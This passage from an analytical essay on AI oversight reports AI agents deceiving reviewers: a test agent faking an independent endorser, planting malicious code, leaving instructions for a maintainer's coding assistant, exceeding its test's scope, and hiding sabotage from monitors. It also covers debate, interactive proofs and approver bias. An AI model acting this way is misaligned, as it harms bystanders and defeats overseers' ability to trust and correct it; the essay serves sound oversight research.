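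A model can also present its work to users in a way that differs from its reasoning. In earlier tests, AISI had models continue work that already contained some sabotage. When that work included reasoning about the sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, the model reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as benign in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why, and warns that the models may have been aware they were being tested, which is an important limitation of this work.

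A company can reduce the problem by planting its tests among real requests, which makes them harder for the agent to recognise. This research shows that good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and a measured correlation of zero between a model's errors and a checker's is open to the same doubt. However, none of the research measured that correlation or showed that any model deliberately made itself look independent.

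### The Double-Cross System

The third route is to corrupt sources that look separate. British intelligence did this in the Second World War. MI5, the domestic security service, caught German spies in Britain and persuaded some to keep reporting to Germany under British control. Other double agents volunteered. The Twenty Committee coordinated the information all these agents sent. Its chairman, J. C. Masterman, wrote in *The Double-Cross System* (1972) that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

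German intelligence could compare the reports of different agents, who appeared to have different jobs, homes and acquaintances. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo, reported on behalf of more than twenty sub-agents, all of them invented. The British controlled what all these sources said, so agreement between them confirmed nothing, and some disagreement would not have proved much either.

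In 1944, several double agents reported that a large army was gathering in south-east England to land near Calais, and fake radio traffic gave the same impression. Three days after the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June, one of the agents, Garbo, reported that this landing was a diversion. The German command kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. It had already leaned towards expecting a landing there, so the agents' reports were not the only reason.

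The British also used the other two routes. They let their agents send true information when it could do little harm, so the agents looked reliable when their reports could be checked against events. For example, before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo wrote an accurate warning, and the British made sure it arrived too late to be useful. British codebreakers were also reading German intelligence messages, so the deceivers could see which reports the Germans believed. An AI agent that can read its reviewers' internal messages would have a similar advantage.

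### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, an AI agent invented supporting witnesses. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks over 122 runs. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

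Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional exercise, and coincidental matches led it to two programmers who had nothing to do with the test. It wrongly concluded that malicious code in one of their projects would help it get into the simulated network. The project was open-source, so anyone could propose a change, but the maintainer decided whether to accept it.

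The agent proposed a change that looked like a bug fix but contained malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed this and posted a public warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent replied through its own account that the change was harmless. It then created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to agree with the first and press the maintainer to accept the change. Gooding adds that the agent timed the comments from the two accounts to make the endorsements look unrelated.

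The agent also wrote directly to the maintainer under false names and left instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. After Demir's challenge, it edited its earlier posts and said the malicious code was an accidental leftover. The maintainer refused the change "for security reasons".

The second account would have looked to the maintainer like a separate source, a user with no stake in the change who had reviewed it and found it safe. The coding assistant would have looked like another separate source. Gooding points out that an agent can generate and coordinate the signals that maintainers rely on, such as a contributor's history and feedback from other users.

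### What saved the veto

A maintainer could not have saved it by counting opinions, because two users in the discussion were in favour of the change and one was against.

The decisive evidence came from the code itself. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The agent could edit its comments and later altered the code, but it couldn't change what Demir had already seen the code do.

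It also helped that the agent had not prepared for Demir. It had researched the project's maintainers, but Demir was there only because more than 20 internship applications had failed and he wanted to improve his portfolio. His arrival had the effect of a random check, though nobody had planned it.

Even so, the agent's arguments nearly worked. Reuters quotes Demir as saying that they "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He then asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about the code, and its answer confirmed his suspicions. Anthropic also makes Mythos 5, so the two may well share some errors. Claude was still useful here because Demir asked it about the code and did not have to rely on the agent's account.

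Finally, somebody had to approve the change before it could go ahead. Gooding contrasts this with one of Anthropic's tests, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to a public software registry. Nobody had to approve the package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it.

It is unclear how much credit the maintainer deserves. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, who might have refused the change even without Demir's warning. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A defence that relies on detecting attempts needs someone to be watching for them at the time, but AISI's own security team noticed the activity only on 28 July, three days after it began, through general monitoring of network traffic. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports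 that AISI has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have overlooked.

### Test conditions and the agent's beliefs

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. The public cannot use the models in this configuration. In the two most serious runs, the instructions also wrongly prohibited the intended way into the network, so the agent had reason to think the task was impossible by permitted means. But this error can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went beyond the test in some runs with correct instructions. AISI observed only a few such events and does not know how likely they are elsewhere.

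Some outsiders think the incident is better evidence about the test than about the agent. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, is more struck that agents from several developers have chosen routes nobody authorised. The two views are compatible, because AISI's decisions gave the agent its opportunity, but the agent invented a German engineer without being told to.

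AISI could not determine when, or how far, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. During the run, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. When Järviniemi and colleagues later asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. A common one was that the project contained a settings file for Claude, but many human programmers use Claude too. Another was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a real person, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the agent continue, which the researchers call motivated reasoning.

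They also restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work, when it was about to submit the malicious code, and used simulated tools so that nothing could reach the internet. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue its task, it went on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

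Five other models, out of seven tested, also frequently continued an attack that, when asked, they described as harmful. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. They suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which would explain the gap without any intent to deceive. Whatever the cause, a company cannot rely on interviewing an AI to find out what it will do at work.

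The agent counts as a misleading source whether or not it thought the maintainer was real, because it made false statements to get its change accepted and the maintainer had to deal with the same false endorsements either way. Its beliefs matter more for prevention, since an agent that sincerely mistakes real people for characters needs a different remedy from one that deceives people it knows are real.

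Motivated reasoning also weakens another source that might look separate, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a different incident, because the model's reasoning justified its actions. The model's mistake was more understandable in the tests where Anthropic's incidents occurred, because Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a reviewer who compares an AI's message with its reasoning is still comparing two things the AI wrote.

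### The reply from strict causal separation

A defender of causal separation can reply that the third route involves no separate sources. The agent wrote the second user's comments, and British intelligence controlled Garbo's sub-agents. Intervening on what the agent or the British wrote would also have changed the supposedly independent evidence. Under the strict definition, neither check was causally separate, so neither case shows that causal separation fails.

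This is correct, but it makes causal separation much harder to establish. The people relying on the evidence could not tell from it that it all came from one source. The fact that the AI has left a source alone so far is not enough either, because a misleading agent may have had no reason to interfere with it until now. To know that the storage provider's records will stay separate, the engineer has to know that the agent cannot write to them or influence the person who reads them out. Showing that a check is robust requires the same kind of claim about what the agent can do.

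Even perfect separation leaves the first route open, because the definition exempts the action itself, which the agent chooses. Suppose the provider's records are beyond the agent's reach and almost always right, but they still list a second copy of one folder after that copy has become unreadable. The agent finds this out and asks to delete the folder. It has not lied or altered the engineer's evidence, but an engineer who trusts the records will approve the deletion.

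## Checks that rely on AI-supplied material and still hold

A check can draw all its evidence from the AI and still be robust, so an engineer who wants robustness doesn't first have to stop the AI from supplying the evidence. The three notions of independence therefore don't form a scale, from uncorrelated errors through causal separation to robustness, in which each notion includes the ones before it.

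### The colour-blind verifier

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her. A man tells her that one is red and the other green. She suspects he is lying and has nobody else to ask.

She puts the balls behind her back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows him the balls and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, he can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance that a liar answers correctly in all 20 rounds is 2^-20, slightly less than one in a million.

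Everything she learns about the colours comes from the man. The check is not causally separate, because changing his answers while leaving the balls alone would change her verdict. She contributes only the coin, which he must be unable to predict or see, because a liar who could see it in a mirror behind her would pass every round.

The balls must also be alike in everything but colour. If both are red but one has a scratch, the man can still answer correctly every time. The test shows only that he can tell the balls apart, so she needs some other reason to believe that they differ in colour.

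### Soundness and the secret challenge

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier, who then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standard requirements. Completeness means an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means no cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability.

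For a veto, completeness limits false blocks and soundness limits misses. The soundness bound applies to every false claim and every strategy, so it limits the worst-case miss rate even if the AI chooses its harmful actions carefully. Behaving well during tests does not help the AI either, because the bound is proved mathematically, not estimated from its past behaviour. The prover can supply all of the verifier's evidence, as long as it does not supply the challenge.

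But real verifiers make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who questions a language model, rejects its claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. A person who carries out each check correctly 99 per cent of the time would accept a true claim after 20 checks only about 82 per cent of the time.

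One example is a conference schedule. The organiser picks one of its J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records of speakers and rooms. A schedule with a conflict fails this check with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI says. But if the schedule violates only one of 50 requirements, the organiser would have to check 48 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the conflict. Random challenges save a lot of work only when a false claim would fail many of the possible checks.

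Mathematics can sometimes spread an error out in this way. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the result as C. In Freivalds' check, which Zhang and colleagues also discuss, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, so a wrong table again passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 2^-20. For large tables, the check takes much less work than multiplying A and B.

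### Keeping several provers apart

A verifier can check more kinds of claim with two provers than with one, if the provers cannot talk to each other. Suppose two provers claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colour of the country on one side. She asks the second prover about either the same country or the one across the border. The answers must match if she asked about the same country twice and differ if she asked about neighbours.

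Provers who can talk to each other can pass every round even when no such colouring exists, by agreeing on two suitable answers after hearing the questions. If they cannot talk, neither knows what the other was asked, so each is in effect reading from a fixed list of colours. When three colours are not enough, either the lists disagree about some country or they give two neighbours the same colour, and enough random questions will reveal the fault.

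Guan and colleagues' definition allows the provers to agree on a strategy beforehand, as long as they do not communicate during the protocol. The provers could even be two copies of one AI with perfectly correlated errors. Neither is separate from the verifier, who relies entirely on their answers. Only the separation between the provers matters, and only as a means to robustness.

A single AI can fill both roles if the verifier can rewind it. In Guan and colleagues' method, the verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model cannot fit its second answer to the first question, because the restored state contains no record of that question. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier does not rewind. Coding agents can usually write files, so the verifier would have to rewind the whole machine.

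The method can also handle tasks that depend on human judgement. The AI answers many small questions, and the verifier has a person answer a random few of them and compares the answers. This works when altering a small share of the answers would not change the overall result, since a false result then requires many false answers. If at least 5 per cent of the answers must be false, 59 random questions will catch a false answer 95 per cent of the time, however many answers there are. In an experiment with an image classifier in place of the person, the verifier typically needed about 76 questions, whereas computing the largest result directly would have taken 67 million.

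Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* why the method needs a restriction of this kind. If a result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. They suggest making results more tolerant of wrong answers by rephrasing questions or asking several people. Classical interactive proofs avoid the restriction by using the internal structure of the computation, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that doing the same for human judgement would essentially mean reading the code that implements it.

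### Machine-checked proofs

The AI-written mathematics of late 2026 is a large-scale example of checking material that comes entirely from an AI. Much of it includes code in Lean, a programming language that can express theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. In slides titled *Lean*, the language's creator tells users that they need to trust only the kernel, not him or his automation.

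Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude finished in eleven days, working largely on its own. The only mathematics or Lean code that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof was 13 million lines long, far too many for anyone to review by hand.

The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what people take it to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that differs from the intended one is more dangerous, because it can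 have a valid proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long. The theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. In Xena's view, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against accidental mistakes, which would probably have made the statement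 false, but weaker evidence against the possibility that an author chose the definitions to make the statement provable.

The prose paper that accompanies a Lean proof needs its own check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until the code passes. They report a mismatch of this kind between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof still establishes its formal statement, but someone who reads only the paper is relying on the AI's account.

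DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reject the whole approach in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that people should believe a theorem only after mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of unread proofs is pollution. This objection carries less weight for a veto, because the person deciding needs to know whether a claim is true and doesn't need the insight a good proof provides. Their worry about regress is more relevant, since the checker is also a program that someone has to check. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that in July 2026 a false "disproof" of a well-known conjecture, produced with AI assistance, exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. A second checker did not have this bug, but *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) notes that a single proof could exploit different bugs in both checkers.

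The same division of labour is possible for software. Ghanem argues that formal verification can restore independence for the kinds of fault it covers, but that no check of the code can reveal a wrong specification. Ghanem therefore leaves authority over the specification to people. An engineer can let the agent write the proof, but has to understand exactly what the proof establishes.

### Debate before a human judge

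Many claims are too vague to state in Lean. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to judge some of them. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a human judge chooses between the answers. Each AI has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large code change and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs.

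Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge with limited computing power can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, which is roughly the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a computation of s simple steps, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

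The theorem guarantees that an honest debater can win no matter what a dishonest one does, so it is useful only if one debater is honest. Chen and colleagues consider this the most worrying of debate's assumptions. The others are that both AIs have a proper incentive to debate and are equally capable. If two copies of a model both want the backup deleted, the one assigned to object can lose on purpose. Proofs with a single prover do not depend on anyone's honesty.

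Even an honest and equally capable debater may fail to find the flaw. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false. An earlier protocol avoided this problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which is a lot of work. In the 2025 protocol, the second debater instead assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the first must identify a probability that is too high or too low. If the flaw is too well hidden for either to find, the second debater can assign low probabilities and win. Some correct arguments also fail, because their conclusions depend on small differences in these probabilities. The protocol therefore accepts more false blocks in order to avoid misses. (An early version of the main theorem contained an error, since corrected.)

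The results with human judges are much less impressive than the theorems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between two answers, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Their initial accuracy was below 50 per cent partly because about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. When a single AI argued for one assigned answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

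Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, worked best and raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Weaker AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, fallacies or length, or to exploit first impressions. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), across debates where it accused the culprit and debates where it accused an innocent person. Liu and colleagues used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average rhetorical trick may have less effect,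 although a misleading AI would also choose tricks that work.

In both experiments, people had to weigh whole arguments. The theorems assume that the judge correctly settles one small question at the end, such as which version of a library the company runs. Liu and colleagues' judges had not read the story, so they had no comparable fact to look up. The experiments don't refute the theorems, but they suggest that debate offers limited protection when the judge has nothing to check.

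Debaters can have some influence even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can slant its statements slightly to convey information about something the judge did not ask about, and still be likely to win. An AI could use this to influence the judge's later decisions.

### Why the notions do not form a ladder

A robust check can still make errors that are strongly correlated with the agent's. In the engineer's year of 1,000 tasks, the agent erred mostly on the 200 hard ones. Suppose a test like the one with the balls worked for these tasks, and the engineer had time for 20 rounds on each easy task but only 10 on each hard one. A harmful request would get through about one time in a million on the easy tasks and about one time in a thousand on the hard ones. The coincident-failure ratio would be about 4, compared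 with 2.5 for the engineer's original judgement, but the worst-case miss rate would be only 0.1 per cent.

In fact, all eight combinations of the three properties are possible:

| Uncorrelated errors | Causally separate | Robust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The engineer compares the full contents of both copies on a machine the agent cannot reach |
| Yes | Yes | No | The engineer's few misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, but the agent knows which requests they are |
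| Yes | No | Yes | A test like the one with the balls, with 20 rounds on every task |
| Yes | No | No | The agent's long justifications mislead the engineer and arouse suspicion in equal measure |
| No | Yes | Yes | A full comparison out of the agent's reach fails at random once in a thousand times, but only on damaged disks, which also confuse the agent |
| No | Yes | No | The engineer and the agent learned the same false rule about duplicate files |
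| No | No | Yes | The same kind of test, with 20 rounds on easy tasks and 10 on hard ones |
| No | No | No | The engineer takes the agent's word for it |

### Which oversight tasks allow such checks

A check that relies on AI-supplied material is robust only if the claim has an exact meaning and a false claim would probably fail the challenge. Large calculations and programs with a complete formal specification often meet both conditions. A schedule meets them only if the organiser has time to check nearly all of it, or if a bad schedule would contain many conflicts.

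The backup partly meets them. The engineer could secretly save 59 randomly chosen blocks of data from the folder, take the folder offline, and ask the agent to produce the same blocks from the supposed second copy. If at least 5 per cent of the data exists nowhere else, the agent will fail at least 95 per cent of the time. The folder has to be offline before the engineer asks, because otherwise the agent could read the blocks from the original. This test could easily overlook a single missing file, so an engineer who needs every file would have to compare everything.

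No test of this kind can establish whether the company still needs the data, whether a user meant to authorise the deletion, whether a message will offend a customer, or whether a plan has side effects that nobody has thought of. These questions have no agreed formal statement, and one overlooked fact can reverse the answer. Debate may reduce such a question to a smaller one, but a person still has to answer that one correctly, and at least one of the AIs has to be trying to expose the truth.

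## How independent human approvers are in practice

Ghanem expects a person's errors to overlap less with a model's than another model's errors would, and this is the best argument for a human veto. But the expectation is about a person who judges alone, and most approvers read a request that the AI has written. Experiments suggest that reading the AI's request removes much of the advantage.

### Shared biases before any contact

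In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared models' errors with those of people on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters in earlier research.

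That contrast is less striking than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Subtracting the same outcome from every forecaster's prediction makes their errors correlate even if their predictions are unrelated. If half the questions turn out "yes", two people who each pick a random number between 0 and 1 will have an error correlation of 0.75. The multiple-choice comparisons by Kim and colleagues are better evidence that models share mistakes.

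Spiro also tested whether people had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The combined human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but also towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found that people moved only an extra 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points between the models' prediction and the earlier human forecast (95 per cent confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7). The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The later human forecasts dated from early 2023, before the three models existed, so the result is weak evidence about people who now consult an AI every day.

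A finding that matters more for a veto is that, even before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate the same kinds of event as the models later did. On technology questions, both put the chances about 25 percentage points too high. The correlation between human and model biases across topics was 0.87, but there were only five topics, and the shared outcomes may inflate this figure too. Spiro attributes the models' biases to learning from what people had written. If so, human writing is a common cause of both sets of errors, and keeping an approver away from the AI will not remove it.

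The human forecasts were still much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. But each human forecast combined the views of at least 20 people, whereas a veto usually depends on one, and the models are now several generations old. The evidence therefore makes it plausible that people who judge alone have an advantage on uncorrelated errors, but it doesn't measure that advantage. Spiro's data don't show whether an approver's misses fall on the same requests as the AI's mistakes.

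### Facts, selection, framing and order

Once the approver starts reading, the AI can influence the verdict through several of the paths described earlier, most directly by supplying the facts or the work itself. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 programmers, mostly students, five security-related tasks. All could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI.

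On four of the five tasks, the programmers with the assistant wrote secure code less often than those without it. Only 3 per cent of them wrote a secure function for signing messages, compared with 21 per cent of the others, and 36 per cent left a database open to a standard attack, compared with 7 per cent. Yet on every task they rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the others did. With only 14 people in the comparison group, the overall difference in security was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.056). Current assistants write far better code, but the finding of misplaced confidence may be less dated. On a task about restricting access to files, programmers with secure solutions reported much less trust in the assistant (an average rating of 1.5) than those with insecure ones (4.0).

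The AI can also influence a verdict through what it leaves out. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people catch such requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

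| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| These details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same information, organised to show the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

The log came from a recorder that did not rely on the agent's account. Showing people this log and the user's original instructions cut the miss rate considerably but led to a few more false blocks. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the further improvement from organising the log may be due to chance, and they describe the whole analysis as exploratory. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people missed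 7 out of 30 with each of the two fuller screens.

According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients in a study by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions at roughly the same rate.

An AI can mislead people even when it withholds a prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI withheld predictions that might be wrong and left clinicians to decide alone. This partly undid the harm from inaccurate predictions. But clinicians who learned that the AI was abstaining made significantly more false negative errors, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find.

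Framing has a large effect when the AI argues for only one side. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants in groups of 25 judged whether an AI's answers were correct. When the AI explained only why its answer was right, a very high share of the answers participants accepted were wrong. That share was lowest when the AI gave both the strengths and weaknesses of its answer. Requests for approval are normally one-sided.

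*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, including its wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers. This helps when an honest AI's mistakes leave visible contradictions, but a deliberately misleading AI would try to remove them.

Whatever people read first tends to anchor their judgement. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate four Amazon products, first from the description alone, then after reading either an AI summary or customers' reviews, and again after reading the other. The summaries had more influence when they came first. Reviews could displace an opinion formed from a summary, but not the reverse. Participants said that the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated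 how much the summaries had swayed them. Choosing a product such as a dog leash for an imaginary friend takes less care than deciding whether to delete a backup, but an engineer who says "I only skimmed the agent's message" may also be underestimating its influence.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the problem is that people read the AI's answer first, an obvious remedy is to have them commit to a judgement beforehand. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time.

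On the meals the AI got wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, while people who saw its suggestion with an explanation did so only 8 per cent of the time. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the AI's answer caused the difference. This is a failure of causal separation, and it also produces correlated errors in people who would often have been right on their own.

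The three remedies were to make people decide first and then let them revise, to show the AI's suggestion only on request, and to delay it by 30 seconds. They worked about equally well and, taken together, raised accuracy on these meals to 27 per cent, recovering a little less than half of the loss. Over all the meals, people with any version of the AI did better than people without it (56 to 57 per cent compared with 42), because the AI was usually right. Hiding an AI's answer altogether therefore lowers people's accuracy when the AI is honest and fairly accurate.

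Experts who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's are also swayed by it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in a sample, and found that after making their own estimate they moved on average about halfway to the AI's. A pathologist who first estimated 20 per cent and then saw the AI's estimate of 60 per cent would typically settle near 40. The study also reports that the pathologists moved whether or not the AI's estimate was better than theirs, and that its influence appeared stronger under time pressure.

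Other recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective measures frustrating, so a busy team is likely to switch them off.

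*AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, the engineer can check for the second copy in a minute if the agent names the exact disk and folder that hold it. But if the agent gives a page of reasons why the copy is complete, the engineer will probably either redo the whole comparison or believe the agent.

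The evidence is therefore clearest on causal separation. Approvers who read the AI's material seldom have this separation, and forming an opinion first only partly restores it if they can still revise that opinion. The engineer's refusal would be causally separate from the agent's message if it were recorded before the message arrived and nothing in the message could overturn it. However, the engineer then could not use any true information in the message either.

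### Persuasion by an AI with an assigned answer

In most of these experiments, the AI was mistaken or incomplete but was not trying to persuade anyone. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI that was trying to persuade people. In the experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were paid for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 people who earned money by persuading. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

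| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone were right 70.2 per cent of the time. The same AI could therefore raise their accuracy by 12 percentage points or lower it by 15, depending on whether it argued for right or wrong answers. As with red-teaming, the 45 per cent error rate under deceptive persuasion is only a lower bound on the worst case. Claude may have been more persuasive than the human persuaders partly because it expressed complete certainty. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which were correlated with higher compliance.

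People learned to resist Claude's wrong answers over the ten questions. Compliance with those answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while compliance with its right answers did not fall significantly. After people had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, their overall compliance dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. They could learn this because they already knew some of the answers and because about half the arguments were false. An agent that was honest in 99 requests and lied in the hundredth would give its approver no earlier lies to learn from.

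There is also evidence that AI advice can have little effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a preregistered experiment, 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. But they were deciding what to do with their own money and needed no facts from the AI to do so. An engineer who doesn't know whether a second copy exists is more like the quiz takers.

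### Models trained on human approval

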